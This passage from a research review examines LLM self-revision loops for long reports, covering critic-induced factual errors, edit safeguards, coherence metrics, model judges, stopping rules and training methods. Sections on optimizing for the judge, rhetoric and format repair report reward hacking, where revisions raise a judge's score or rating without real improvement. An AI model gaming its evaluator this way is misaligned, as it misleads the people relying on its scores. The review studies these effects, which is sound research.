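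He and Martens (2026) observed this kind of damage in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. Their models wrote short explanations of another program's predictions, such as whether a student would pass an exam. The system could check every explanation against a table that listed the four most important factors in order, with their values and whether each made the outcome more or less likely.

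In some versions of the system, a coherence critic proposed revisions using four templates: change one phrase to another, insert a phrase, delete a phrase, or reorder sentences. The writing model was instructed to change only what the feedback mentioned. Some edits were helpful, such as replacing "however" with "in addition" where two factors pointed the same way. But the critic also suggested grouping all the favorable factors together, although their order was supposed to show their importance.

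About 30 of the 100 original explanations contained factual errors. After two revisions without the coherence critic, the checker reported errors in 5 to 12 of the 100, depending on the model. When the critic was added to the same system, that rose to between 24 and 41. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the versions with the critic kept revising explanations that were already correct, while the others left those alone. But He and Martens examined Claude's faulty explanations and found that misleading advice from the critic was the main cause of the errors. The critic was given only the text, not the table, so it could not check which changes would make an explanation false. He and Martens found smoother wording in a sample of the revisions, but did not measure coherence.

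The literary translation study mentioned earlier, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested revision on longer texts. Models revised their translations one sentence, one paragraph, or one section of about 2,000 words at a time, and always saw the full original and the full first translation. Revising by sentence typically changed 25 to 40% of the words, while revising a whole section often changed less than 5%.

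A request to revise a whole document can therefore produce very different amounts of change. The translation models could copy most of their draft, whereas LangChain's agent repeated its research and wrote a new report. In a revision loop, copying most of the draft may leave a structural fault in place, while writing a new one may discard sound text.

Professional translators then assessed more than a million words from four of the models. After a general request for improvement, scores for style and terminology rose by 3.7 to 6.6 points. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the weakest model but fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points for the other three. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the model's uncertainty about a word predicted no better than chance whether it would change that word.

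The choice of reviser also matters. When a weak model revised a strong model's translation, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9. When DeepSeek revised its translation without seeing the original, fluency rose by 2.0 points but accuracy fell by 3.8. A model that revises a report should therefore be given the cited passages. The study cannot show whether models move paragraphs well, because a translation normally keeps the order of the original.

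### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model what to leave alone. Chen and colleagues tested this with two of their agents. GPT-4.1 turned each request into a list of local edits, and a fixed instruction told the agent to make only those edits and avoid rewriting the whole report. As an alternative, they gave the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, which could search the web. After content feedback, the results were:

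| Agent | Method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in supported share of cited claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ordinary revision | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Ordinary revision | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

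Both remedies considerably reduced the damage to content, but only the edit plan with DR Tulu avoided a loss of citation quality. They helped less when the feedback was about format. Coverage still fell for both agents, and break rates stayed between 12 and 17%. Local instructions are therefore worth using, but revision can still damage parts of a draft that were sound.

In these tests, the model still had to produce the complete report, so it could change sentences outside the plan. A stricter method would have the model return only the replacement passages and a program insert them, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Tan and colleagues merged revised sentences back into the document this way, but they let the model revise every sentence. None of these studies tested a report in which most of the text was locked.

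A strict limit on edits can also block the right repair. In one explanation that He and Martens examined, the factors were in the correct order, but the phrase "most critically" made the least important one sound more important than it was. The feedback called for reordering the sentences and changing nothing else. The writer left the text unchanged, so the error remained. A loop with locked passages should therefore let the model ask to unlock more of the text when the planned edit cannot work.

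The loop could also compare the two versions claim by claim. Let K₀ be the set of claims in the old version, K₁ the set in the new one, and D the claims that the instructions said to delete. The comparison then gives two lists:

- **Accidental losses:** claims in K₀ that are in neither K₁ nor D. The model should restore them.
- **New claims:** claims in K₁ that are not in K₀. Each one needs a source.

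Chen and colleagues extracted individual claims to score reports, but did not use them to protect a draft during revision. The closest test is He and Martens's fact checker, which compared each explanation with the table and reported errors to the writer. In its simplest form, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the number of faulty explanations from 30 to 3 after two revisions, but it had only four factors to check. In a ten-round run with five models, the checker still reported 27 errors at the end, 23 of which were its own misreadings. A report with 60 claims would give such a checker many more chances to report an error where there was none, and comparing claims would also miss damage to their order.

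Citations need separate protection because a revision can keep a claim but drop its source. The loop could store each claim with its citation and the supporting passage, and keep them together when it moves or merges paragraphs. DeepSeek's results suggest that keeping more citations is associated with fewer losses, but no experiment here forced a model to keep them. The loop would also have to recheck each citation after changing the wording. If it merges "neap tides have a small range" with "neap tides occur twice a month", a source for the first statement may not cover the second.

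## Measuring coherence and deciding when to stop

Revision can make a report harder to follow even when it keeps every claim and citation. The last step of the loop therefore needs a judgment of coherence, J, to decide whether the new draft replaces the old one. Available measures range from readers' scores to automatic counts, though few suit a draft whose sentences are fine but whose paragraphs are in the wrong place.

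### Human ratings

If coherence is an impression that readers form, as Mann thought, human ratings measure it most directly. Readers usually score a text on a short scale, and researchers average the scores. But readers often disagree. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) used ratings of texts that continued an expository prompt. Even with partial credit for near misses, the annotators' kappa was only 0.324. Their rank correlation was 0.529.

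Averaging over more readers helps. If ρ is the correlation between two readers, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k readers:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If we treat 0.529 as an ordinary correlation, the reliability is 0.53 for one reader, 0.77 for three and 0.85 for five. Using five careful readers for every long report is expensive, which is the main reason to want an automatic measure.

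### Sentence order and shared entities

The oldest automatic test of a coherence measure is whether it scores a text higher than the same text with its sentences shuffled. According to *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025), a model passed this test 97.88% of the time by 2021. Passing is weak evidence that a measure can guide revision, because a weak draft seldom looks like a good text with its sentences shuffled.

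Other measures track the people and things a text mentions. The entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, and records how entities carry over from one sentence to the next. The entity graph links sentences that share an entity. Let n be the number of sentences, and let wᵢⱼ be 1 if sentences i and j share an entity and 0 otherwise. A simple score is then the average number of later sentences that each sentence connects to:

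E = (1/n) Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs with i < j

Giora's examples show that this score can rank an incoherent passage above a coherent one. The incoherent passage about Ronit, Uri and Orit mentions school in three of its four sentences, so it scores 0.75 out of a possible 1.5. The coherent passage about Prague, Tel Aviv and Jaffa scores 0 because it has no shared references.

Liu and Strube trained models to sort texts into low, medium and high coherence, combining shared entities with the discourse relations that a parser found between neighboring sentences. On emails, forum posts and business reviews that experts had rated, accuracy was 60.1% from the text alone, 61.8% with entities, 62.5% with relations and 63.2% with both. A model trained on one company's emails reached only 53.8% on the other kinds of text. Matching readers' judgments is evidently much harder than spotting shuffled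 sentences.

In one experiment directly relevant to the revision loop, they gave an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model a list of the links between sentences, and its accuracy on the same texts rose from 40.9% to 46.9%. Explicit labels can therefore help a model judge coherence. But a separate parser produced these labels, and they described relations between sentences, which paragraph intents do not. The model was also still wrong more than half the time.

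### Counting errors and comparing structures

A count of errors is easier to check than a single score, because each error points to a passage. In *BooookScore* (2023), GPT-4 reads a summary of a book sentence by sentence and looks for eight types of coherence error. The score is:

number of sentences without an error / number of sentences

GPT-4 reported omissions more readily than human annotators and duplication less readily, which is a problem for a revision loop that has to find duplicate paragraphs. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models that marked errors in text agreed moderately with people overall, though they could match the agreement among crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test.

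Checking for contradictions is narrower than measuring coherence. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a checker that supports each contradiction it reports with quotations. In long machine-written stories, contradictions tended to appear around the middle. A report can be free of contradictions and still be poorly planned, so this kind of checker can supplement a measure of coherence but not replace it.

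Word-overlap measures are worse than either. *SNaC* (2022) found that shuffling or repeating sentences in a summary did not lower its ROUGE score. The ROUGE gains that Yin and colleagues got from stating intents are therefore no evidence of better coherence.

Another approach is to parse two texts into RST trees and compare them. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of relation k in the two trees, one simple measure of the difference is:

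D = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the texts have no relation in common. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) compared relations similarly and found that people built deeper structures, while models relied more on elaboration and cause. When a model polished a human text, the human structure remained, which is consistent with the concern that asking a model to improve a draft mostly changes its wording. *QUDsim* (2025) compared texts by the questions they answer rather than by their relations, and found that models' structures resemble one another more than they resemble human ones.

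It is unclear how well such comparisons match readers' ratings of coherence. A text can differ from human writing and still be easy to follow, and parsers make many mistakes on large groups of units. The choice of features also matters. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a set of five measures in which a wider range of implicit relations counts as a sign of coherence. Adding "therefore" to a paragraph makes a relation explicit, so it could lower this score while making the paragraph easier to read.

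### Model judges

Most recent studies ask a language model to score coherence. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to consider logical flow, clear structure, consistent argument, organization and readability, write an explanation, and give a score from 1 to 5. Because this one score covers several qualities, a report might gain a point for its headings alone.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 model judges on four tasks. For coherence, the judges rated 250 summaries that experts had already rated from 1 to 5. Each judge received two wordings of the same instruction, and each wording twice, so that the researchers could separate the effect of rewording from random variation. In the table, the last column shows how much further agreement fell when the wording changed:

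| Task | Best judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer | Fall in agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | 96.0% | 50.0% | 5.7 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 89.9% | 50.0% | 3.4 points |
| Which response did people prefer? | 89.2% | 50.0% | 4.5 points |
| How coherent is the summary? | 45.2% | 34.8% | 18.1 points |

The best coherence judge was only ten points better than one that always answered 4. The five-point scale explains part of this. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the effect of rewording shrank by 59%, and most of the original disagreements were by a single point. The judges may therefore rank summaries better than their exact scores suggest. Many of the judges were also small or mid-sized, and none came from OpenAI.

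When a loop accepts a revision because its score rose from 3 to 4, the rise is probably noise much of the time. It would be safer to ask which of the two drafts is easier to follow, wording the question several ways and showing the drafts in both orders. The high accuracy on preferences is encouraging, but it was measured on pairs of answers where a clear majority of human voters preferred one. A draft and its revision may be much closer in quality.

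### Optimizing for the judge

A judge's weaknesses matter more once a model revises its text to raise the judge's score, because the score can rise without an improvement in what it is supposed to measure. This is called reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications.

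In each of five rounds, one copy of a model judged each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. Human annotators with a background in the humanities used the same rubric. Three scored each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Human scores for the other qualities leveled off after one round or eventually declined.

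When the same model was given each essay without the earlier feedback and drafts, its scores were close to the human ones, so using a model as judge does not by itself explain the inflation. Pan and colleagues also varied whether the writer and the judge were each given one or three earlier rounds. When both had the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they had different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

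GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, and the rubric did not cover organization. The result still supports giving the judge only the finished drafts, although self-bias can persist even when a model isn't given the earlier rounds.

Later work shows related problems in different settings. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to edit documents for readability, fluency and grammar. The program preserved 93% of the content when training included a penalty for changing the meaning, but 62% without it, because deleting words is an easy way to raise a readability score.

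Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise research abstracts ten times. A Gemini model judged ten of these revision series and preferred the final version every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 5.0 out of 5. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether the abstracts improved or GPT-5.5 only moved toward a style that another model rates highly.

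### Rhetoric and AI reviewers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested more directly whether presentation sways current models. They took 120 submissions to a machine learning conference and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite them, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Each rewrite pushed one aspect of the presentation in one direction. Five models then reviewed the papers. The average changes in overall rating, on a scale that runs up to 10, were:

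| Aspect | Stronger or more explicit | Weaker or less explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Signposting most resembles what a revision loop might do. Listing a paper's contributions explicitly raised its rating by 0.14 points more than weaving them into the text. The effect is small, and some of it may be deserved, since clear signposts help readers. But across the rewrites, changes in the overall rating followed the scores for soundness and contribution more closely than the score for presentation. The reviewers seem to have taken confident framing as a sign of better science.

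Telling the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment did not solve the problem. This stricter prompt lowered average ratings by 1.36 points but did not consistently shrink the effects of rewriting. More rewriting also had limited returns. When Opus 4.8 strengthened all six aspects at once, ratings under the standard prompt rose by 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, with little further gain after three. GPT-5.5's rewrites raised ratings by only 0.08 points after three rounds. Rewriting in response to a review did no better on average than rewriting a second time without one.

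The starting score had a much larger effect. Papers that a reviewer first rated 1 to 3 gained 1.42 points on average after the combined rewrite, while those rated 8 to 10 lost 0.88. Li and colleagues point out that regression to the mean may explain part of this. A very low rating is often partly bad luck, so a second rating tends to be higher even if the paper stays the same. A loop that revises only low-scoring drafts will therefore appear to help even if its revisions do nothing.

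### Format repair

A revision can also gain points by making an answer readable to the scoring program. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied this in mathematics, coding and short-answer questions. A program extracted the model's final answer from its text and marked the response wrong if it found none. Some first attempts ran out of space before stating an answer, or copied a placeholder from the prompt. A revision that then stated the answer properly looked like a correction.

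The researchers divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = content change + answers recovered − answers lost

The content change covers only questions where the program could read the answers both before and after revision. "Recovered" means right answers that became readable after revision, and "lost" means right answers that became unreadable. On one multiple-choice test, revision raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by 14.5 points, but the content change was only 0.8 points.

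The choice of prompt could even reverse the apparent effect of revision. Revision lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same test by 5.3 points with a prompt that often led to unfinished answers, but raised it by 8.0 points with a repaired prompt. Despite that apparent gain, the content change under the repaired prompt was a small loss of 2.3 points.

Chen and colleagues then kept the original reasoning and forced the model to add a readable answer. Where unreadable answers were common, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, so something besides formatting may have improved. There were also real gains of 1 to 5 points on short trivia questions. They did not test prose, but their results are a good reason to recheck other reports of successful self-correction.

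The revision loop risks both errors because it makes structure more visible. Suppose a model finds that a paragraph labeled "definition" doesn't define a neap tide. It could add the missing definition, or add a heading and the sentence "This paragraph defines neap tides". A judge that looks for clear structure might reward either change. A first draft might also have a broken heading or citations that the scorer can't read. Repairing these would raise the score, but any careful second pass might have fixed them without labels.

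### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, and the evidence mostly favors a small number. In *GIER* (2025), one measure of how well a model found supporting evidence rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. On another task, the model found more of the relevant sentences each round but also included more irrelevant ones. *Writer-R1* (Zhao et al.) found only small gains beyond five rounds. These are averages, so a fixed limit will be too low for some drafts and too high for others.

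A score threshold adapts to the draft. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when another round is worth its cost. Let x be the best score so far, from 0 to 1, β the value of a perfect score, c the cost of a round, and x′ the best score after one more round. The value of being at round k is:

Vₖ(x) = max{βx, −c + E[Vₖ₊₁(x′)]}

The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the expected value of continuing. Low-scoring answers gained more from another round than high-scoring ones, so the best policy is to stop once an answer scores above a certain threshold. On 50 programming tasks, three models made most of their progress in the first three or four of ten rounds, while costs rose steadily. But Hammar and colleagues scored the code by running it. A coherence score is much noisier, so a score that is high by chance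 could stop the loop too soon.

Keeping the best draft so far protects against a bad last round. The result can never get worse if the judge is perfect, but a noisy judge may pick a draft only because random error raised its score. For example, if five drafts are equally good and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.58 points above the true quality on average. A different judge should therefore score the chosen draft before anyone reports an improvement.

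The loop could also stop when the critique finds no more faults, but this rule depends on the critic's ability to recognize a finished text. In *ATLAS* (2026), a critic in a Self-Refine loop accepted the first answer to most questions, so the loop ended without revising them. One variant required the critic to reject each draft until there had been at least two revisions. With a labeler prone to false alarms, the loop may never stop.

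Finally, the loop can stop when the text hardly changes. Wu and colleagues required two rounds in a row in which fewer than 2% of characters changed and the word count changed by less than 3%. At the model's default settings, abstracts reached this point after an average of 2.4 rounds. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for revising telescope proposals, stops when a new draft is very similar to the last one and its score has risen by less than one point, or after three rounds. Stopping when the text is stable saves money, but a stable draft may still contain a misplaced paragraph that the model never detected.

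For long reports, a sensible default would be to revise for at most two or three rounds and keep the earlier draft unless a fresh judge prefers the new one regardless of which it sees first. Nobody appears to have tested how this combination affects coherence.

### Controls for a fair test

The test proposed earlier already includes revision without labels and with shuffled ones. A few more controls would rule out other explanations for a higher score:

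| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give labels without rationales | The types help without the reasons |
| Write several new drafts and choose the best | Extra computation helps |
| Add signposts to the original draft and change nothing else | The judge rewards visible structure |
| Score the original draft a second time | Low scores rise by chance |

To control for computation, researchers should count every token the model writes in the loop, including labels, critiques and revisions. If the loop uses as many tokens as four complete drafts, the model should get four independent attempts in the control condition. The computation used to choose among them counts too.

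Before the judge scores the versions, a program should remove all intent tags and give every version the same spacing, heading style and citation format. Researchers could also test the judge as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does, by adding blank lines, extra spaces and indentation to a text. If these changes alter the score, the judge is unsuitable. Reports that a scoring program could not read before revision should be counted separately, as in the study of format repair.

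Human readers should make the final comparison without knowing which condition produced each version. They could read the two versions in random order and say which was easier to follow. If readers prefer the labeled revision 60% of the time, a study needs about 194 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split at the 5% significance level. Having several readers judge the same pair makes that comparison more reliable, but it is not a substitute for testing more reports. The researchers should also measure the break rate and check the citations, since readers may prefer a smoother report that has lost some of its evidence.

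## Training models to reflect and revise

So far the revision loop has depended on prompts, and prompted models often miss faults in their drafts or damage sound text while fixing them. Training might teach a model to revise better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Disco-RAG, tested this for writing in *R2-Write*. They first examined what models already gain from reasoning before they write.

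### Why reasoning helps little with writing

In each of the three pairs of models compared, one model answered directly and the other first wrote out extended reasoning. Reasoning raised scores on WritingBench by only 0.3 to 1.2%, but it doubled or tripled them on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students.

Qwen3-8B gives the cleanest comparison, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on raised its score from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench and from 20.9 to 67.3 on the AIME. The other two pairs are separately trained models, so something besides reasoning may have affected their scores.

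To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the models' reasoning. On mathematics problems, the models often verified a result or went back and tried another approach, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing tasks, they mostly set subgoals, planning the text but rarely checking it.

This doesn't prove that the missing checks explain the small gains. A model can tell when a sum is wrong, but it may have no equally good way to tell when a paragraph is in the wrong place, so more checking might not help. Training a model to check its writing would settle this by showing whether the writing improves.

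### How R2-Write makes its training examples

Liu and colleagues define reflection as finding problems in the current draft, and revision as proposing and carrying out a solution. Few existing texts show a writer doing either, so they generated their own examples:

1. **Write a rubric.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes criteria for each request. Some are specific to the request, and others cover general qualities such as fluency and completeness.
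2. **Choose hard requests.** For each request, they subtract the score of a Qwen model's answer from the score of a reference answer. From about 30,000 requests for creative writing and research reports, they keep those with the largest gaps.
3. **Draft and judge.** A writer model drafts an answer. A judge model scores it against the rubric and explains what is wrong.
4. **Turn the feedback into a reflection.** The writer restates the judge's comments as its own thoughts, using phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and proposes a repair.
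5. **Revise and judge again.** The writer produces a new version, and the process keeps it only if the score has risen.
6. **Repeat.** The rounds end when the score passes a threshold or the writer reaches a fixed limit.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 3,000 of these examples. The fourth step is the unusual one because it presents outside criticism as self-criticism. The trained model writes without a judge, so it has to learn to make the kind of comment the judge would have made. If this works, it addresses the bottleneck Kamoi and colleagues identified, which was producing reliable feedback rather than acting on it.

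### A reward for each reflection

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. Liu and colleagues used another 5,000 requests and two rewards, both judged by DeepSeek-V3.1.

The answer reward, Rₐ, is 1 if the judge prefers the model's answer to the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the reference. For the process reward, Rₚ, a language model first extracts every passage in which the writer recognizes a problem and proposes a solution. The judge then asks three questions about each one:

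- Is the problem real?
- Does the proposed change fit the rubric?
- Does the final answer carry out the change?

A reflection earns +1 if all three answers are yes, and −1 otherwise. Rₚ is the average over all the reflections, and the total reward is:

R = αRₐ + (1 − α)Rₚ if Rₐ > 0, and R = Rₐ otherwise

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The condition Rₐ > 0 prevents a model from earning points for impressive reflections that lead to a poor answer.

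Averaging rewards caution. A model that makes one sound reflection gets Rₚ = 1, while a model that makes four sound ones and one mistaken one gets (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, though it may have repaired four times as many faults. This bias is reasonable for a draft that is mostly sound, because false alarms can easily outnumber real faults. But the average doesn't directly reward finding every fault.

The formula can also give a tie a lower reward than a loss. If α is 0.5, a model that ties with the reference after making only bad reflections gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, whereas it would have got 0 for losing. A reward that never went below zero for a tie would avoid this.

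### How much the reflections add

Qwen3-8B rose from 71.8 to 83.8 on WritingBench, close to GPT-5's 85.9. The table also shows how many of the key points its reports covered on DeepResearch Gym, a test of research writing in which the models receive the source material:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | Key points covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.4 | 68.8 |
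| Imitating a larger reasoning model | 78.8 | 66.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| R2-Write's final answers, without the reflections | 76.7 | 65.7 |
| R2-Write's answers and reflections | 80.7 | 70.1 |
| The same, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 71.6 |
| The same, with the process reward added | 83.8 | 72.5 |

Imitating a larger model and then using ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 8.4 points of the 12-point gain on WritingBench. R2-Write adds the other 3.6, of which 1.6 come from the process reward.

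It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from reflection itself. Training on the final answers alone gave 76.7, compared with 80.7 when the reasoning was included, but that control removed planning as well as reflection. The model that imitated a larger one learned from full reasoning and scored 78.8, but its examples had not gone through several rounds of judging and improvement. A cleaner control would pair R2-Write's final answers with reasoning that only plans. Without that control, a fair guess is that reflection contributes two to four points, though it could be less.

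The process reward increased the share of sound reflections and made the reasoning about 20% shorter than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the test of soundness used the same three questions as the reward, so the increase mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. The effect on the final texts is better evidence.

None of these results measures coherence separately, so a model could achieve them all without moving a paragraph. When Liu and colleagues sorted the helpful revisions by type, 70% of those on WritingBench and 41% of those on DeepResearch Gym fell under "quality enhancement", which combines coherence with completeness, clarity and depth. On DeepResearch Gym, another 35% corrected facts or logic, often where the draft contradicted the material it was supposed to use.

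### Paying only for refinements that help

R2-Write evaluates each reflection on its merits, whereas Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, evaluate refinement by its result. Their model can revise while it is still reasoning toward an answer, before it has a complete draft. It starts a marked passage, corrects or extends what it has written so far, and then continues. The model decides whether, when, and how often to do this.

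The reward has three parts. The model gets 1 point for using the markers properly and loses 1 for misusing them, and a judge model gives the answer between 0 and 1 for accuracy. For the third part, the researchers have the model answer the same question several times without refinement and average the accuracy of these answers. With a small margin ζ to allow for noise, the refined answer then gets:

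- +1 if it beats the average by more than ζ
- −1 if it falls short of the average by more than ζ
- −0.5 if the difference is no larger than ζ

Suppose the unrefined answers average 0.60 and ζ is 0.10. A refined answer that scores 0.80 gets the full point, but one that scores 0.65 loses half a point because its refinements made no clear difference. This penalty can teach the model to avoid the unnecessary changes discussed earlier.

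Han and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. One set, XSum, asks for summaries of news articles and measures their similarity to reference summaries. Qwen3-8B's scores were:

| Method | Average of ten sets | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 60.9 | 36.3 |
| Prompt to refine while answering | 51.4 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of refinement | 52.6 | 36.3 |
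| Self-Refine, after answering | 65.0 | 50.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 53.0 |

Asking the model to refine as it went lowered its average score by 9.5 points, and showing it examples lowered the score by 8.3. This kind of refinement helped only with reinforcement learning. This is the clearest evidence here that training can achieve something prompting doesn't, though it doesn't cover long documents. On summaries, the task closest to writing a report, ordinary Self-Refine got most of the same gain without training.

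Some details of the study don't fit together. According to the text, Self-Refine made every model worse without outside help, but the results table shows an improvement for both models. In a sample of 384 questions, the trained model reportedly corrected 235 of the 267 that the original model got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of eight points.

The choice of reward mattered a good deal. In a test with the older Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers replaced the comparison with a bonus for any refinement at all. This bonus led the model to refine needlessly, and its average score fell from 61.7 to 56.2. Comparing with one unrefined answer instead of several lowered the score to 57.2, presumably because a single answer may be unusually good or bad by chance.

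### Learning the requirements instead

A model might write better drafts if it learned what a request requires, even without being trained to revise. *Writer-R1* takes this approach. Its generated rubrics can guide revision, as described earlier, but Zhao, Zu and colleagues built them mainly to train the model to write a good answer the first time.

They expanded a set of 6,000 writing requests to 19,000 and had Qwen3-32B create a rubric for each. For about 15,000 requests, the same model wrote five answers, and the small model learned from the one that scored highest on the rubric. The remaining 4,000 or so served for reinforcement learning. If sₖ is the answer's score for quality k and mₖ the maximum, the reward is:

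r = Σ sₖ / Σ mₖ

The writing model receives the rubric its text has to meet before it starts writing. This happens both in training and afterwards, when RubricGen-4B supplies a rubric for each new request. Huang and colleagues recommended roughly this when they objected to weak first prompts.

On WritingBench, Qwen3-4B improved as follows:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
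| Fine-tuning without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Fine-tuning with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuning with rubrics built in three stages | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

About three quarters of the gain came before reinforcement learning, and that part depended on how the rubrics were made. Rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step did not improve the score during fine-tuning, while those built in the three stages described earlier raised it by 9 points on a 100-point scale.

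Four experts also scored anonymized texts on similar criteria. Their average rating rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The larger version reached 0.871 on WritingBench, or 87.1 on the scale R2-Write uses, compared with 83.8 for R2-Write's version of the same Qwen model. The two studies don't seem to have scored texts in quite the same way, since LongWriter-Zero got 80.2 in one and 76.6 in the other. They also used different training data, so I wouldn't conclude that one method is better. But Writer-R1 shows that a small model can make gains of this size without learning to revise. Any claim that training in reflection helps should therefore include a comparison with a model trained to know the requirements in advance.

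### Learning to edit

Two other studies train models to change existing text. In *RLDE*, the document editor mentioned earlier, Parkar and colleagues give the program four possible actions for each sentence: leave it alone, insert something, delete something or replace something. An edit covers at most five tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and another model fills in any new words. The program receives a reward after each edit, based on the change in three automatic measures:

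R = 0.40 × readability + 0.35 × predictability + 0.25 × grammar − penalties

The penalties apply when an edit changes a paragraph's meaning too much or cuts it below 80% of its previous length. The first penalty prevents the deletions described earlier, which cut the text to 55% of its original length. Leaving a sentence alone carries no penalty, while an edit that fails to change the text carries a small one, so training doesn't encourage needless edits. Three linguists judged 12% of the program's edits unnecessary or harmful, compared with 22% of GPT-4's.

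These annotators also rated the coherence of 350 complete essays. The average rose from 2.8 to 4.4 out of 5, just below GPT-4's 4.6. That is a large improvement for such small edits, but many of the essays were by learners of English, and sentences full of grammatical errors are hard to follow in any order. None of the program's four actions can move a misplaced paragraph.

Parkar and colleagues deliberately left coherence out of the reward. They measured it partly by how similar neighboring sentences were, and a model could raise that score by repeating words or adding transitions such as "furthermore". Leaving the measure out let them keep it as an independent test.

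The other study, *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (Liu and Litman, 2026), trains on human revisions labelled with the purpose of each edit, such as clarity, fluency, coherence, style or change of meaning. These revision intentions differ from paragraph intents, which describe the purpose of the paragraph itself. A writer might revise a paragraph whose intent is "definition" to make it clearer, to make it more fluent or to correct a claim about neap tides, and it would still be a definition. A revision loop could use both kinds of label, the paragraph intent for what the paragraph is meant to do and the revision intention for what the next edit should achieve.

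The method trains a model in two stages. The model first learns to identify the intention behind an edit from the text before and after it. Starting from what it learned in the first stage, it then learns to make an edit given the original text and the intention. To save computation, the researchers adjust only the layers that seem to matter most.

Liu and Litman scored the results by averaging three measures of overlap with human edits. On single sentences from Wikipedia, research papers and news articles, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 45.3 when prompted with examples, 60.8 after similar training without the first stage, and 61.4 with both stages. Across three models and three sets of texts, the first stage helped in eight of nine comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points. They ran each setting once, so some of these differences may be noise.

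Learning to recognize why people revise may therefore help a model revise slightly better. The study can't show whether naming an intention helps, because every method received the intention along with the text. Overlap with human edits is also only a rough guide to quality. In one example, the human editor replaced "less than optimal" with "inefficient" and the model chose "suboptimal", which also works. The coherence edits were few and small, such as joining two actions with "and".

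### Rewards for order and structure

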